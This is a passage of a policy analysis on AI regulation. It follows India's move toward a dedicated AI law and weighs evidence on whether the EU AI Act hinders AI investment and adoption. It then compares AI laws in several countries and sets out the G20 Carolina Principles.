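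If she is right, Europe's weakness is a poor reason for India to avoid regulation, which makes one of the main American arguments much less convincing. But a fragmented market and heavy rules could both hold companies back, so her explanation doesn't prove that the rules are harmless. India also shares part of Europe's problem, because its companies have to serve customers in dozens of languages.

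Sachin Kakkar, an engineering site director at Google, said on a panel on 20 February that "copy-pasting" regulations or standards from international markets may not always work, and that rules should reflect local needs. Business Today reported that he gave the EU and the United States as examples of such markets, and warned that imported rules could create barriers for Indian startups. He wanted developers, communities and the government to create standards together.

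His colleague Gail Kent gave an example at another session, saying that Indian users rely heavily on voice, video and images, and that this changes the safety problems companies have to solve. A safety test of typed English questions would reveal little about how a chatbot responds to spoken Tamil. A country that copied foreign tests could pay for compliance and still miss the failures that affect its own people.

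Google has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells AI in India and would have to comply with an Indian law. "Co-creation" would also let it help write the standards, while small Indian companies and the people affected by AI have fewer staff to send to the meetings where standards are written. This is a reason for the government to keep the final decision, but it does not undermine the point about language, which anyone can check. Kakkar's argument does not support having no rules, and he went further than American officials by warning against copying the United States as well.

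The Indian government used similar reasoning about industrial policy. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its annual Economic Survey from January 2026, argued against imitating the AI strategies of advanced economies. Because India is short of capital, computing power and energy, the chapter favored several sector-specific approaches under one vision. It is mainly about what India should build, but a country with few specialists to spare also has reason to be careful about which regulatory system it adopts.

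### From "not yet" to a planned law

On 19 December 2025, India's government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the country did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The first sign of a change came in April. Senior officials told the journalist Aashish Aryan that the new AI Governance and Economic Group was likely to push for a unified legal framework for every company offering AI in India, including the makers of language models and chatbots. One official said that AI posed different challenges from those addressed by the rules for internet companies (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). The officials were anonymous, so this was not yet public policy.

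Indian officials sent mixed messages in June. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the news agency PTI that the IT Act long predated the rapid rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework. But on 25 June, S. Krishnan told reporters on the sidelines of a Pax Silica summit that it was "not yet time" to regulate and "still time for innovation". He added that the government would not hesitate to regulate when the time was right, according to Deccan Chronicle. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries working on technology supply chains, which India had joined in February.

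On Friday 3 July, eight days later, Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He said his ministry could prepare a draft but would not predict when a law might emerge. On 9 July he said the ministry would begin talks with interested groups and start drafting, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

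By 19 July Krishnan was describing "a well-calibrated set of rules" with safeguards that AI platforms must follow. He said India had exchanged views with the EU and Pax Silica members, but that designing the framework would take time. The government still did not intend to copy the EU's AI Act or the lighter American approach, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

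By early July, India's government had accepted that it might need a dedicated AI law, and its position grew firmer in the autumn. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days and said it would form the basis for AI regulations. On 23 October, he said AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation.

The consultation paper was late. On 6 December, about a month after the deadline, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on recent developments in advanced AI models. The government had not published a draft bill by then either.

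### Why the government changed its mind

Officials gave several reasons. Krishnan said that the IT rules and other existing laws had been adequate for early problems such as deepfakes, but that India might now need something more. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) linked the change to cyber threats as well as deepfakes. Vaishnaw pointed to the age of the IT Act. The committee behind the Guidelines had already wanted to update that law, but thought amendments would be enough.

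On 19 July, Krishnan gave the reason that bears most directly on the American advice. He said the loudest voice against regulating AI had been American, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models", which he took as a sign of how much thinking had changed. He was probably referring to the 12 June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models from foreign users.

The comparison is only partly fair. That order restricted exports for national security reasons. It gave users no rights and set no lasting standards for developers, so a US official could defend it and still oppose a law like the AI Act. But Krishnan was right that the US government no longer left every model release up to the company, which made it harder for US officials to tell India that regulation was premature.

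The order is unlikely to explain the change by itself. Thirteen days after it, Krishnan was still saying that it was too early to regulate. But he had just met American officials who were considering a review of new models before release. Those meetings may have influenced him, but neither he nor Vaishnaw has said what led to the change. The April report suggests that parts of the government had wanted a law for months. If so, the American example may have been a convenient argument for a decision already under way.

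### What the law might contain

Officials have described the planned law only in outline. In *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, a Hindi report for Business Standard, ओझा (2026) said the government might create a broad risk framework that companies would have to follow when launching new AI services in India. The government was also considering changes to safe harbour, AI companies' liability and rights over data.

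In October, Vaishnaw said safety was the most important subject and singled out deepfakes. He also said that "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law" and that industry would have a large role in carrying out the rules (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). India has therefore kept its techno-legal approach despite the change of policy.

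A compulsory risk framework would resemble the EU's approach more than anything in the Guidelines does, but it need not include the AI Act's conformity assessments or its long list of high-risk uses. India could pass an AI law and still follow Sriram Krishnan's advice not to copy Europe's. It has, however, abandoned the view that it needs no dedicated law, the part of its policy that American officials had most reason to praise.

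### A proposal to borrow from the EU

Jeet Pattanaik wants India to go further in Europe's direction. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026), an essay published on 30 September, proposes an Indian AI Act that borrows the EU's risk-based design, takes account of Europe's mistakes and builds on India's own digital infrastructure. He also wants the Act to hold the government to the same standard as business.

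His main example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice. A computer system used by the state of Telangana had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a man of a similar name who owned a car. Thousands of families lost benefits through the same system and had to prove that they were poor. No law required officials to explain or check the decision.

Pattanaik argues that India's existing rules would not prevent another such case, since most target platforms and private companies. He also objects that many come from a single ministry, without a vote in parliament, which makes them easy to issue and reverse. In March 2024, for example, MeitY told companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models, a stricter release rule than the EU had at the time. It dropped the requirement about two weeks later after industry protested.

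The Guidelines contain much of the argument against his position. The committee warned against compliance-heavy rules while the industry was young. It wanted India to collect evidence of actual harm, through a national database of AI incidents, before deciding which uses were risky. A list of high-risk uses written before that evidence exists might burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones. Indian regulators also have limited capacity, as the committee acknowledged, and even the EU fell behind schedule on its AI Act.

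The Telangana case raises another objection. The system matched names badly and officials trusted the result, but a law that defined AI narrowly might not cover such a program. A simpler rule, that nobody loses a food ration until an official has checked the case and explained the reason, would protect families whatever software the state used. Parliament could put that rule in welfare law, the kind of sector-specific regulation that both the Guidelines' committee and Kratsios favour.

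Pattanaik could reply that India has had years to write such a rule and hasn't. The committee also said it wanted evidence of harm, and the Telangana case provides some. The EU's list of high-risk areas includes public benefits. His proposal is strongest where it would apply to the government, because a family can't choose a different welfare office. Duties on government departments would also cost most startups nothing. The case for applying the whole high-risk system to private vendors is weaker, because Europe doesn't yet know whether that system works.

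## Whether the EU law slows AI

The American advice depends on the factual claim that European regulation holds AI back. This is a reason not to copy the AI Act only if Europe lags in AI, regulation is one of the causes, and the AI Act contributes to the effect. If the GDPR or another law is responsible instead, a country could copy the AI Act without the same harm.

### Investment, computing power and models

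Europe is far behind the United States in private AI investment. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $20.9 billion into European ones, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The American total grew 160% from the previous year, and the European total grew 7%. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion, not counting money from China's large state funds.

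Britain, Canada and Japan have no law like the AI Act, but they are also far behind the United States in AI investment. Britain attracted $5.9 billion, Canada $4.3 billion and Japan $1.1 billion, compared with $4.4 billion for France and $3.9 billion for Germany. So avoiding such a law does not bring in American levels of investment, and much of the gap must come from something particular to the United States. The Next Web (2026) reported that California alone received $218 billion.

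Europe also lags far behind in AI models. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30. Stanford's previous report counted three from Europe in 2024. Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank.

The EU was behind the United States in AI investment before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In 2023 it attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States, according to figures from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness cited in *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni 2025). The Act did not create this gap, but it could have widened it, because investors had known since the Commission's proposal of April 2021 that some law was coming.

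### Does American business use AI four times as much?

Countries deciding whether to copy the Act will mostly buy AI rather than build frontier models, so business adoption may matter more to them. In an article about the New Delhi summit, CEPA's Anda Bologa writes that only 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, and that the American figure is "closer to 80%".

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, published the 20% figure in *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). It surveys firms with at least 10 staff, outside farming, mining and finance, and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition or text generation. Each firm counts equally, regardless of size.

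The nearest American equivalent is a Census Bureau survey of employers of all sizes. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of them reported using AI in at least one business function in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). On these official figures, businesses in the EU and the US appear to use AI at about the same rate.

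Bologa's article does not explain where the 80% comes from. A likely source is *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026). It cites a November 2025 survey of American executives, which found that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. That is a share of workers, not of firms, and the two can differ widely. For example, if one company has 910 employees, nine others have 10 each, and only the large one uses AI, then 10% of the companies have adopted AI but 91% of the workers are employed by an adopter.

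Weighting by employment explains only part of the difference. When Census Bureau researchers weighted their own survey this way in a working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the American rate rose from 18% to 32%. The remaining gap between 32% and 78% must come from who answered and what the surveys asked. Executives may know more about their firms' AI than whoever fills in a government form, or they may feel pressure to report using it.

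The European Central Bank found that 70% of the euro area firms it surveyed used AI, though only 7% used it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users*. Comparing that 70% with the Census Bureau's 18% to argue that Europe is far ahead would be the same mistake in reverse.

The apparent tie between the official figures is also misleading. Eurostat gives firms a list of eight technologies, and a firm may recognise one it would not have called AI. Eurostat also asks for the person responsible for the firm's technology and, unlike the US survey, does not limit its question to a two-week period. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) dealt with part of this problem by using a narrower question, asked in both surveys in early 2025, about whether firms used AI to produce goods or services.

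They then estimated the American rate under Eurostat's broader definition. European countries where more firms use AI in production also have more firms using it for any purpose, so the researchers applied that relationship to the American production figure. This assumes that American firms follow the European pattern. They also asked identical questions of workers in the United States and six European countries, including Britain.

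The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, also surveys firms in Europe and the United States. It published its results in *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition and match US companies* (2025).

| What the researchers compared | Europe | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in production, early 2025 | 4% | 7% | Bick and colleagues |
| Firms using AI for any purpose, early 2025 | 20% | 34% (projected) | Bick and colleagues |
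| Workers using generative AI in their jobs, early 2026 | 32% | 43% | Bick and colleagues |
| Firms using generative AI, 2025 | 37% | 36% | EIB |

The United States is probably ahead, but by a factor of less than two rather than four. The bank's survey is the exception, but even there, 81% of American firms that used AI did so in more than two activities, compared with 55% in the EU. American workers also spent 5.2% of their working hours using generative AI, more than three times the share in Germany, France or Italy. Europe therefore lags most clearly in how much companies use AI after adopting it.

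European adoption is also rising quickly. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. Part of the rise between 2024 and 2025 came from Eurostat adding an eighth item to its list of AI technologies. In Germany the share reached 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026). The Act hasn't stopped European companies from adopting AI, though they might have adopted it faster without the Act.

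### What holds European companies back

Eurostat asks firms that considered AI why they do not use it, and firms can give several reasons. In 2025, 70% named a lack of expertise, 54% said the legal consequences were unclear and 53% worried about breaking data protection rules, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Only 18% thought AI would not be useful.

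This evidence for the American side is weaker than it first appears, because these firms made up only 11.1% of the enterprises the survey covers, and 54% of 11.1% is about 6%. If that 6% had all adopted AI as soon as the law was clear, the EU's rate would have risen from 20% to about 26%, still short of the 34% projected for the United States. The calculation leaves out companies that never considered AI because of the rules, and products that nobody offered them. It also counts every legal worry as a result of European law, though a firm anywhere might wonder who pays if an AI system causes damage.

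AI adoption also varies widely between countries under the same AI Act. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives Eurostat's figures of 42% for Denmark and 5.2% for Romania. A shared law cannot explain this eightfold difference, although it could reduce adoption in every country. Britain, which has left the EU but kept a data protection law based on the GDPR, offers a rough check on that possibility. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 36% of British workers used generative AI, more than in any of the five EU countries but well below the 43% of American workers.

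The same researchers tried to account for the transatlantic gap in AI adoption statistically. Differences in occupations, industries, firm sizes and workers' backgrounds accounted for 55% of it. When they added whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, they could account for nearly all of it. This suggests that management matters, but regulation could still play a part, because European managers may discourage AI out of fear of breaking the law. The findings are correlations and do not establish the cause of low adoption.

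Four other explanations deserve as much attention as regulation:

- **Capital.** Training a frontier model costs far more than most European venture funds can provide. Csernatoni notes that promising companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha have struggled for money and turned to foreign investors.
- **Energy.** Draghi's report found that European companies paid two to three times the American price for electricity. That matters a great deal to someone building a data centre, and very little to a shop buying a chatbot.
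- **A fragmented market.** In the European Investment Bank's 2025 survey, 62% of firms called the EU market for their main product fragmented, according to the EIB (2025).
- **Talent.** In that survey 79% of firms named a shortage of skilled staff as a barrier to investment, Finance Connect reported. Higher salaries abroad also draw AI specialists away, although Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

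Csernatoni, a researcher at Carnegie Europe, argues that these problems hinder European AI far more than regulation does. She gives good reasons to think they matter but does not compare their effect with that of regulation. She also attributes American dominance to state-backed investment, which is hard to reconcile with $285.9 billion of private investment in one year. Regulation is also partly to blame for the fragmented market, since companies face different national rules on matters such as tax and employment. The lesson for other countries is to keep their rules uniform, which is the purpose European officials give for the AI Act.

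### What compliance would cost

The most quoted estimates come from a 2021 study for the Commission, led by Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank. For an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, the team estimated that meeting the proposed requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. A company with no quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

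These figures are for a company that starts from nothing. A maker of medical devices already has a quality management system, and a careful developer already tests its products for accuracy.

Later in 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the study to estimate that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The CEPS researchers objected that the think tank had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although only high-risk systems would bear that cost. If one system in ten is high-risk, a 17% cost on those systems averages 1.7% across all systems.

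The critics had a stronger case about small companies. If the job tool company from the earlier examples had no quality management system, complying in the first year would cost it between €222,000 and €359,000 on the 2021 figures, or 2.2% to 3.6% of its €10 million turnover. In later years it would pay about 0.7% of turnover for upkeep, plus the cost of any new product. The simplified procedures for small firms should reduce these amounts, but nobody knows by how much.

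More recent figures also cover other laws. The EIB estimated in 2025 that the time firms spend meeting all regulatory requirements costs them 1.1% of turnover, or 1.8% for small and medium-sized firms. For the job tool company, 1.8% would be €180,000, so its first year under the Act could more than double its regulatory bill. In November 2025 the Commission estimated that its proposed simplification of digital rules would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but most of that package concerned other laws, such as those on data and cybersecurity.

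All of these are forecasts or averages. Companies will produce the first real accounts of what the high-risk duties cost once they have to comply.

### Products that reached Europe late

Delayed products are the most visible evidence that European rules slow AI. These are among the best-known cases:

| Product | First release | EU release | What the company or regulator cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection questions from the Irish regulator |
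| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection, after the Irish regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest platforms. It requires Apple to let rival companies' products work with the iPhone's features. Apple objected that this would put users' privacy and security at risk.

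Meta went further in 2024 and declined to offer EU-based companies the versions of its Llama model that can process images. It blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment without naming a law. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over using people's posts as training data, which the GDPR covers.

The American side is right that EU law delayed some AI products in Europe. In the four cases in the table, the delays ranged from three to eighteen months. But none of the companies singled out the AI Act. The reasons Apple, Google and Meta gave would not apply in a country that adopted the Act without the EU's competition and data protection laws.

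Companies also have a motive to blame a law they want changed, and they may hold a product back for other reasons, such as translation or a shortage of computing power. But a list like this misses startups that decide not to sell in Europe. Most of these products arrived in the end, but they might not in a small country with a similar law, because the extra engineering is easier to justify for the EU's 450 million residents.

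### What happened after the GDPR

The best precedent for the AI Act is the GDPR, which J.D. Vance cited in Paris. Economists have compared outcomes before and after it took effect in May 2018.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture capital deals in EU technology companies with deals in American ones over the same months, so that a worldwide boom or slump would not distort the result. After the GDPR took effect, the EU had 17.6% fewer deals a week relative to the United States, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. The study covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison would also exaggerate the total loss.

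*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. The store serves the whole world, so the researchers had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, and other changes to the store could account for some of the fall. Some of the apps that left may have survived only by misusing personal data. But the researchers estimated that many of the new apps that were never released would have become popular.

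*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, provides the best support for the argument about incumbents. They tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. Shortly after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market had become 17% more concentrated. Websites tended to keep Google and drop its smaller rivals. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

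Taken together, the studies make it hard to believe that a large European technology law does no harm. But the AI Act may not do as much harm as the GDPR, which reaches far more businesses. None of the three studies set out to measure how much privacy people gained, so they cannot show whether the GDPR's benefits outweighed its harms.

### Why nobody can yet measure the Act's effect

Eurostat collected its 2025 figures in the first quarter of that year, when only the AI Act's bans and its duty to train staff had taken effect, both on 2 February. The 20% adoption rate that critics cite against European regulation therefore provides almost no evidence about the Act's effect. The high-risk duties, which affect the most businesses, still have not taken effect.

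The Act could still have affected founders and investors who anticipated its rules. Someone deciding in 2024 whether to start a hiring software company would have thought about the rules it would face in 2027. Csernatoni, who defends regulation, concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors before they start, whether or not the reputation is deserved. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI startups, led by the German initiative appliedAI, half expected the Act to slow innovation and 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. But they were responding to a draft that lawmakers later changed, and what founders consider doing is a poor guide to what they will do.

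The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and could already be having effects, but they apply to few companies, and the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. A delay in releasing a model would also be hard to attribute to these duties, because the same companies must comply with the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act. Axios reported in September that OpenAI also faces stricter duties for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act.

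A better test will be possible after December 2027. Researchers could compare AI tools for hiring, which the Act lists as high-risk, with AI tools for tasks it does not list, and see whether the number of new hiring tools falls in the EU but not in Britain. However, many companies may hurry to release tools in 2027 to qualify for the exemption for existing systems, in which case a drop in 2028 would partly reflect early releases rather than products that Europe lost.

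### Whether new things are "default illegal"

Elon Musk made the broadest version of the American claim at the G20 meeting in September. Kratsios asked him what foreign governments should and should not do, and Musk said that new things must be "default legal" and that in the EU they are "generally default illegal". He was talking about European regulation as a whole, but the meeting was partly about AI policy, and Axios reported the remark as criticism of the EU's approach to AI.

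Under the AI Act, developers need no permission to release most AI, including frontier models. In the Act's opening recital, lawmakers wrote that national governments may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it.

Musk's description is closest to the truth for high-risk systems. From December 2027, it will be illegal to put a new one on the market until its provider has shown that it meets the requirements. Most providers will assess their own systems, so the obstacle will usually be the work of showing compliance rather than an outside body refusing approval. Products such as medical devices are an exception.

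It is unclear how many systems this affects. In 2021, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. In 2023, appliedAI's researchers assessed 106 business systems under the draft law. They judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not classify the other 40%. Lawmakers later added the exemption for tools that pose little risk, which should have settled some of those cases. Companies that still can't tell whether their products are high-risk have a more serious complaint than Musk's.

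The United States also prohibits some new things until a regulator approves them. A company needs Food and Drug Administration approval to sell a new medicine, and Musk's company SpaceX needs a federal licence to launch a rocket. Both governments require approval where they think a mistake would be dangerous enough, but the EU does not require it for most AI systems.

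## Which model other countries are following

South Korea, Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam had passed AI laws, and Brazil's Senate had approved a bill, before Sriram Krishnan warned against the AI Act in New Delhi. All of these measures except Japan's treat some AI uses as riskier than others, as the EU law does, but none copies it in full. Japan's law has no risk tiers or fines.

The US continued its campaign after the summit. On 2 September 2026, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the US-proposed Carolina Principles. Within weeks, leaders of several G20 members called for mandatory safety testing of frontier models, which is closer to the European position.

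### How EU rules spread abroad

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad, either because other governments copy them or because companies apply them worldwide. The GDPR spread both ways. Brazil modelled its 2018 data protection law on it, and Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers everywhere.

Governments had a practical reason to copy the GDPR. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, so a similar law could win business for local companies. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, because a Brazilian company selling a hiring tool in Europe will have to meet the European requirements whether or not Brazil has adopted similar ones.

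Companies that comply with EU rules can spread them to other countries even if no other government acts. Suppose a company sells software in Europe and in 20 other countries, none of which has an AI law. Following the AI Act in those countries too would cost it €100,000 a year. Keeping a separate version for them would cost €250,000 a year, because engineers would have to test and update two products. The company would save €150,000 a year by selling the European version everywhere, and customers in the other 20 countries would get a product built to European rules.

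The law professor Anu Bradford lists five conditions for the Brussels effect: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a target that can't easily move out of reach, and a product that is hard to split by region. The EU has the market, but the AI Office's small staff leaves some doubt about the EU's capacity to regulate. For AI, a lot depends on whether the product is hard to split by region, since a company would keep separate versions if that were cheaper.

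The Act's model duties should spread abroad through companies more readily than its high-risk and transparency duties. Training a frontier model costs so much that a company is unlikely to train a second one just for Europe, so a safety fix made for the AI Office may also reach users in Kenya. In contrast, a company can easily limit a notice for job applicants to Europe.

Companies can also release a product late in Europe or not at all, as Apple and Meta have done. South Korean companies seem to treat the Act mainly as a cost of exporting. In *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*, a ZDNet Korea report, 이 and 남 (2026) found that the industry expected the EU's new enforcement powers to have little extra effect at home, because South Korea already had its own law, but that companies expanding abroad had to prepare.

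A small country could let Europe regulate the model makers and save itself the expense. Its people might get safer models, but its officials could not demand test results or fine anyone, and companies could stop applying the European rules there at any time.

### AI laws in five countries

CEPA's Anda Bologa wrote after the New Delhi summit that few countries were rushing to copy the AI Act. That is true of the Act as a whole, though more countries are copying parts of it. The table compares the EU law with four laws in force and the bill that Brazil's Senate passed.

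| | Status | Risk tiers | Duties for powerful models | Main authority | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since August 2024, applying in stages until 2028 | Bans, high-risk systems, transparency duties, everything else | Yes, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | AI Office and national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026 | "High-impact" AI, with no list of banned uses | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (under €20,000) |
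| Japan | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 | None | None | A cabinet headquarters led by the prime minister | None |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | High, medium and low risk, plus prohibited acts | No separate set of duties | Ministry of Science and Technology | Left to government decree |
| Kazakhstan | In force since 18 January 2026 | High, medium and low risk, plus bans | No separate set of duties | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development | Small fixed sums |
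| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Bans, high-risk systems, everything else | Yes | Data protection authority, working with sector regulators | R$50 million per breach, with a limit of 2% of turnover for companies |

Brazil's bill is the closest to the AI Act. The senators borrowed the Act's bans, its list of high-risk uses, its duties for general-purpose models and the idea of tying fines to turnover. They left out much of the EU's product-safety system, including the CE mark, and relied more on assessments of how a system affects people. They also went further than the Act by proposing that AI companies pay copyright holders for works used in training. The bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, at the start of 2026.

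Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the country's AI law on 17 November 2025. It bans several practices that the EU also bans, such as harmful manipulation and social scoring, and requires labels on AI-generated content. Lawmakers did not adopt the EU's duties for frontier models or its large fines.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025. Lawmakers borrowed one of the harder parts of the EU system, the conformity assessment for high-risk AI. The EU exempts many older systems from its high-risk duties, but Vietnam requires them to comply by March 2027, or by September 2027 in health, education and finance.

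South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, puts extra duties on AI in sensitive areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. The company in the earlier examples, whose tool ranks job applicants, would have to manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain the tool's results. Lawmakers left out the EU's list of bans and nearly all of its financial penalties. The government can fine a company for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying an order to fix a breach.

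Japan borrowed almost nothing from the EU AI Act. Its 2025 law mainly promotes AI research and use. The government can investigate harmful cases and advise companies, which are supposed to cooperate, but the law contains no penalty if they refuse. Other Japanese laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, still apply.

The maximum fines under these laws differ widely. If the job tool company, with its turnover of €10 million, broke the high-risk rules in Europe, it could be fined up to €300,000. Under the 2% limit in Brazil's bill, the maximum would be €200,000 if all its sales were in Brazil. In South Korea it would be less than €20,000, and Japan's AI law would impose no fine. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million in Europe but still less than €20,000 in South Korea.

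A large company might ignore a fine that small, although it could still care about its reputation or government contracts. The smaller penalties partly answer the American objection, because a startup is less likely to stay out of a market for fear of a ruinous fine, but it would still face the cost of complying.

### What South Korea has learned so far

South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam borrowed the idea of duties for risky AI from Europe. They began applying these duties in early 2026, more than 20 months before the EU's own high-risk duties are due to start.

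The South Korean government spent the first year more on guidance than on punishment. In *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, a report for the news agency Newspim, 심 (2026) wrote that this approach was attracting attention as a reference for regulation elsewhere. The headline attributes the view to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which has an obvious interest in gentle enforcement.

Companies have still had trouble working out what the law requires. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November that it was unclear who had which duties. She also said the law lacked adequate procedures for deciding who was responsible when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident. 김 (2026) reported her criticism in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, under a headline about confusion over which systems count as high-impact. Dropping the large fines did not solve this problem, which the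 EU also faces with its high-risk category.

The South Korean government is now combining its general law, the Basic Act, with a more sector-specific approach. On 6 November its national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Defence and security will get separate legislation because the Basic Act does not cover them.

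It has also added measures to promote AI. Under amendments that took effect on 21 July, public bodies are to consider AI products first when they buy, and people who have difficulty using AI are to receive support, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). US and EU officials could both find something to praise in this combination.

### The Carolina Principles, clause by clause

The G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Their agreed text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, contains 24 aims in three parts. The ministers wrote about "emerging technologies" in general and never mentioned AI by name, although AI was the main subject of the public debate around the meeting.

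The first part is about research. The ministers aim to:

1. fund basic research that attracts private investment
2. combine public, private and venture money
3. support infrastructure for experiments
4. cut the paperwork for research grants
5. consult companies and academics about priorities
6. help turn publicly funded research into products
7. share useful results from abandoned projects

None of these aims conflicts with the AI Act, which exempts AI made only for scientific research.

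The second part is about getting technology from the laboratory to the market. Here the ministers aim to:

1. offer regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision, and some exemptions from rules
2. pay for results where ordinary funding does not work well
3. support testing in real conditions
4. use what the tests show to write or revise regulations
5. speed up permits for pilot projects
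6. give early users clear guidelines
7. use public purchasing to create early markets
8. connect researchers with companies

The exemptions in the first aim apply only "where appropriate" and as existing law permits. The EU can easily accept this, because the AI Act already requires member states to provide sandboxes. The fourth aim even assumes that governments will sometimes develop new regulations.

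Most of the American argument is in the third part, on adoption. The table lists each aim beside the EU policy that seems to fit it best.

| Aim | What the ministers agreed to aim for | What the EU could point to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" | The Act works alongside laws on medical devices, machinery and other products |
| 2 | Focus new regulation on novel problems and gaps in existing law | No single sector's law covers general-purpose models |
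| 3 | Rely on existing law "where possible" and keep the rules clear and stable | One set of definitions for 27 countries |
| 4 | Promote standards that set a result and let companies choose the method | Technical standards for high-risk systems, once they are ready |
| 5 | Update rules that no longer suit the technology | The Digital Omnibus |
| 6 | Consider what people lose when adoption is delayed, "among other factors" | Most AI systems need no approval |
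| 7 | Support secure and trustworthy infrastructure | The EU's AI factories |
| 8 | Build trust through training and digital literacy | The duty to help staff understand AI |
| 9 | Promote voluntary international cooperation | Talks with other governments on testing and standards |

The third aim is the most awkward for the EU. The ministers want rules to stay "clear, stable, transparent, evidence-based, and predictable" once governments have set them, but the EU postponed its high-risk duties at the last moment. An American official could also fairly use the sixth aim against those duties, because the EU would have to show that it had considered what people lose when useful products arrive late.

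### No clause against new AI regulators

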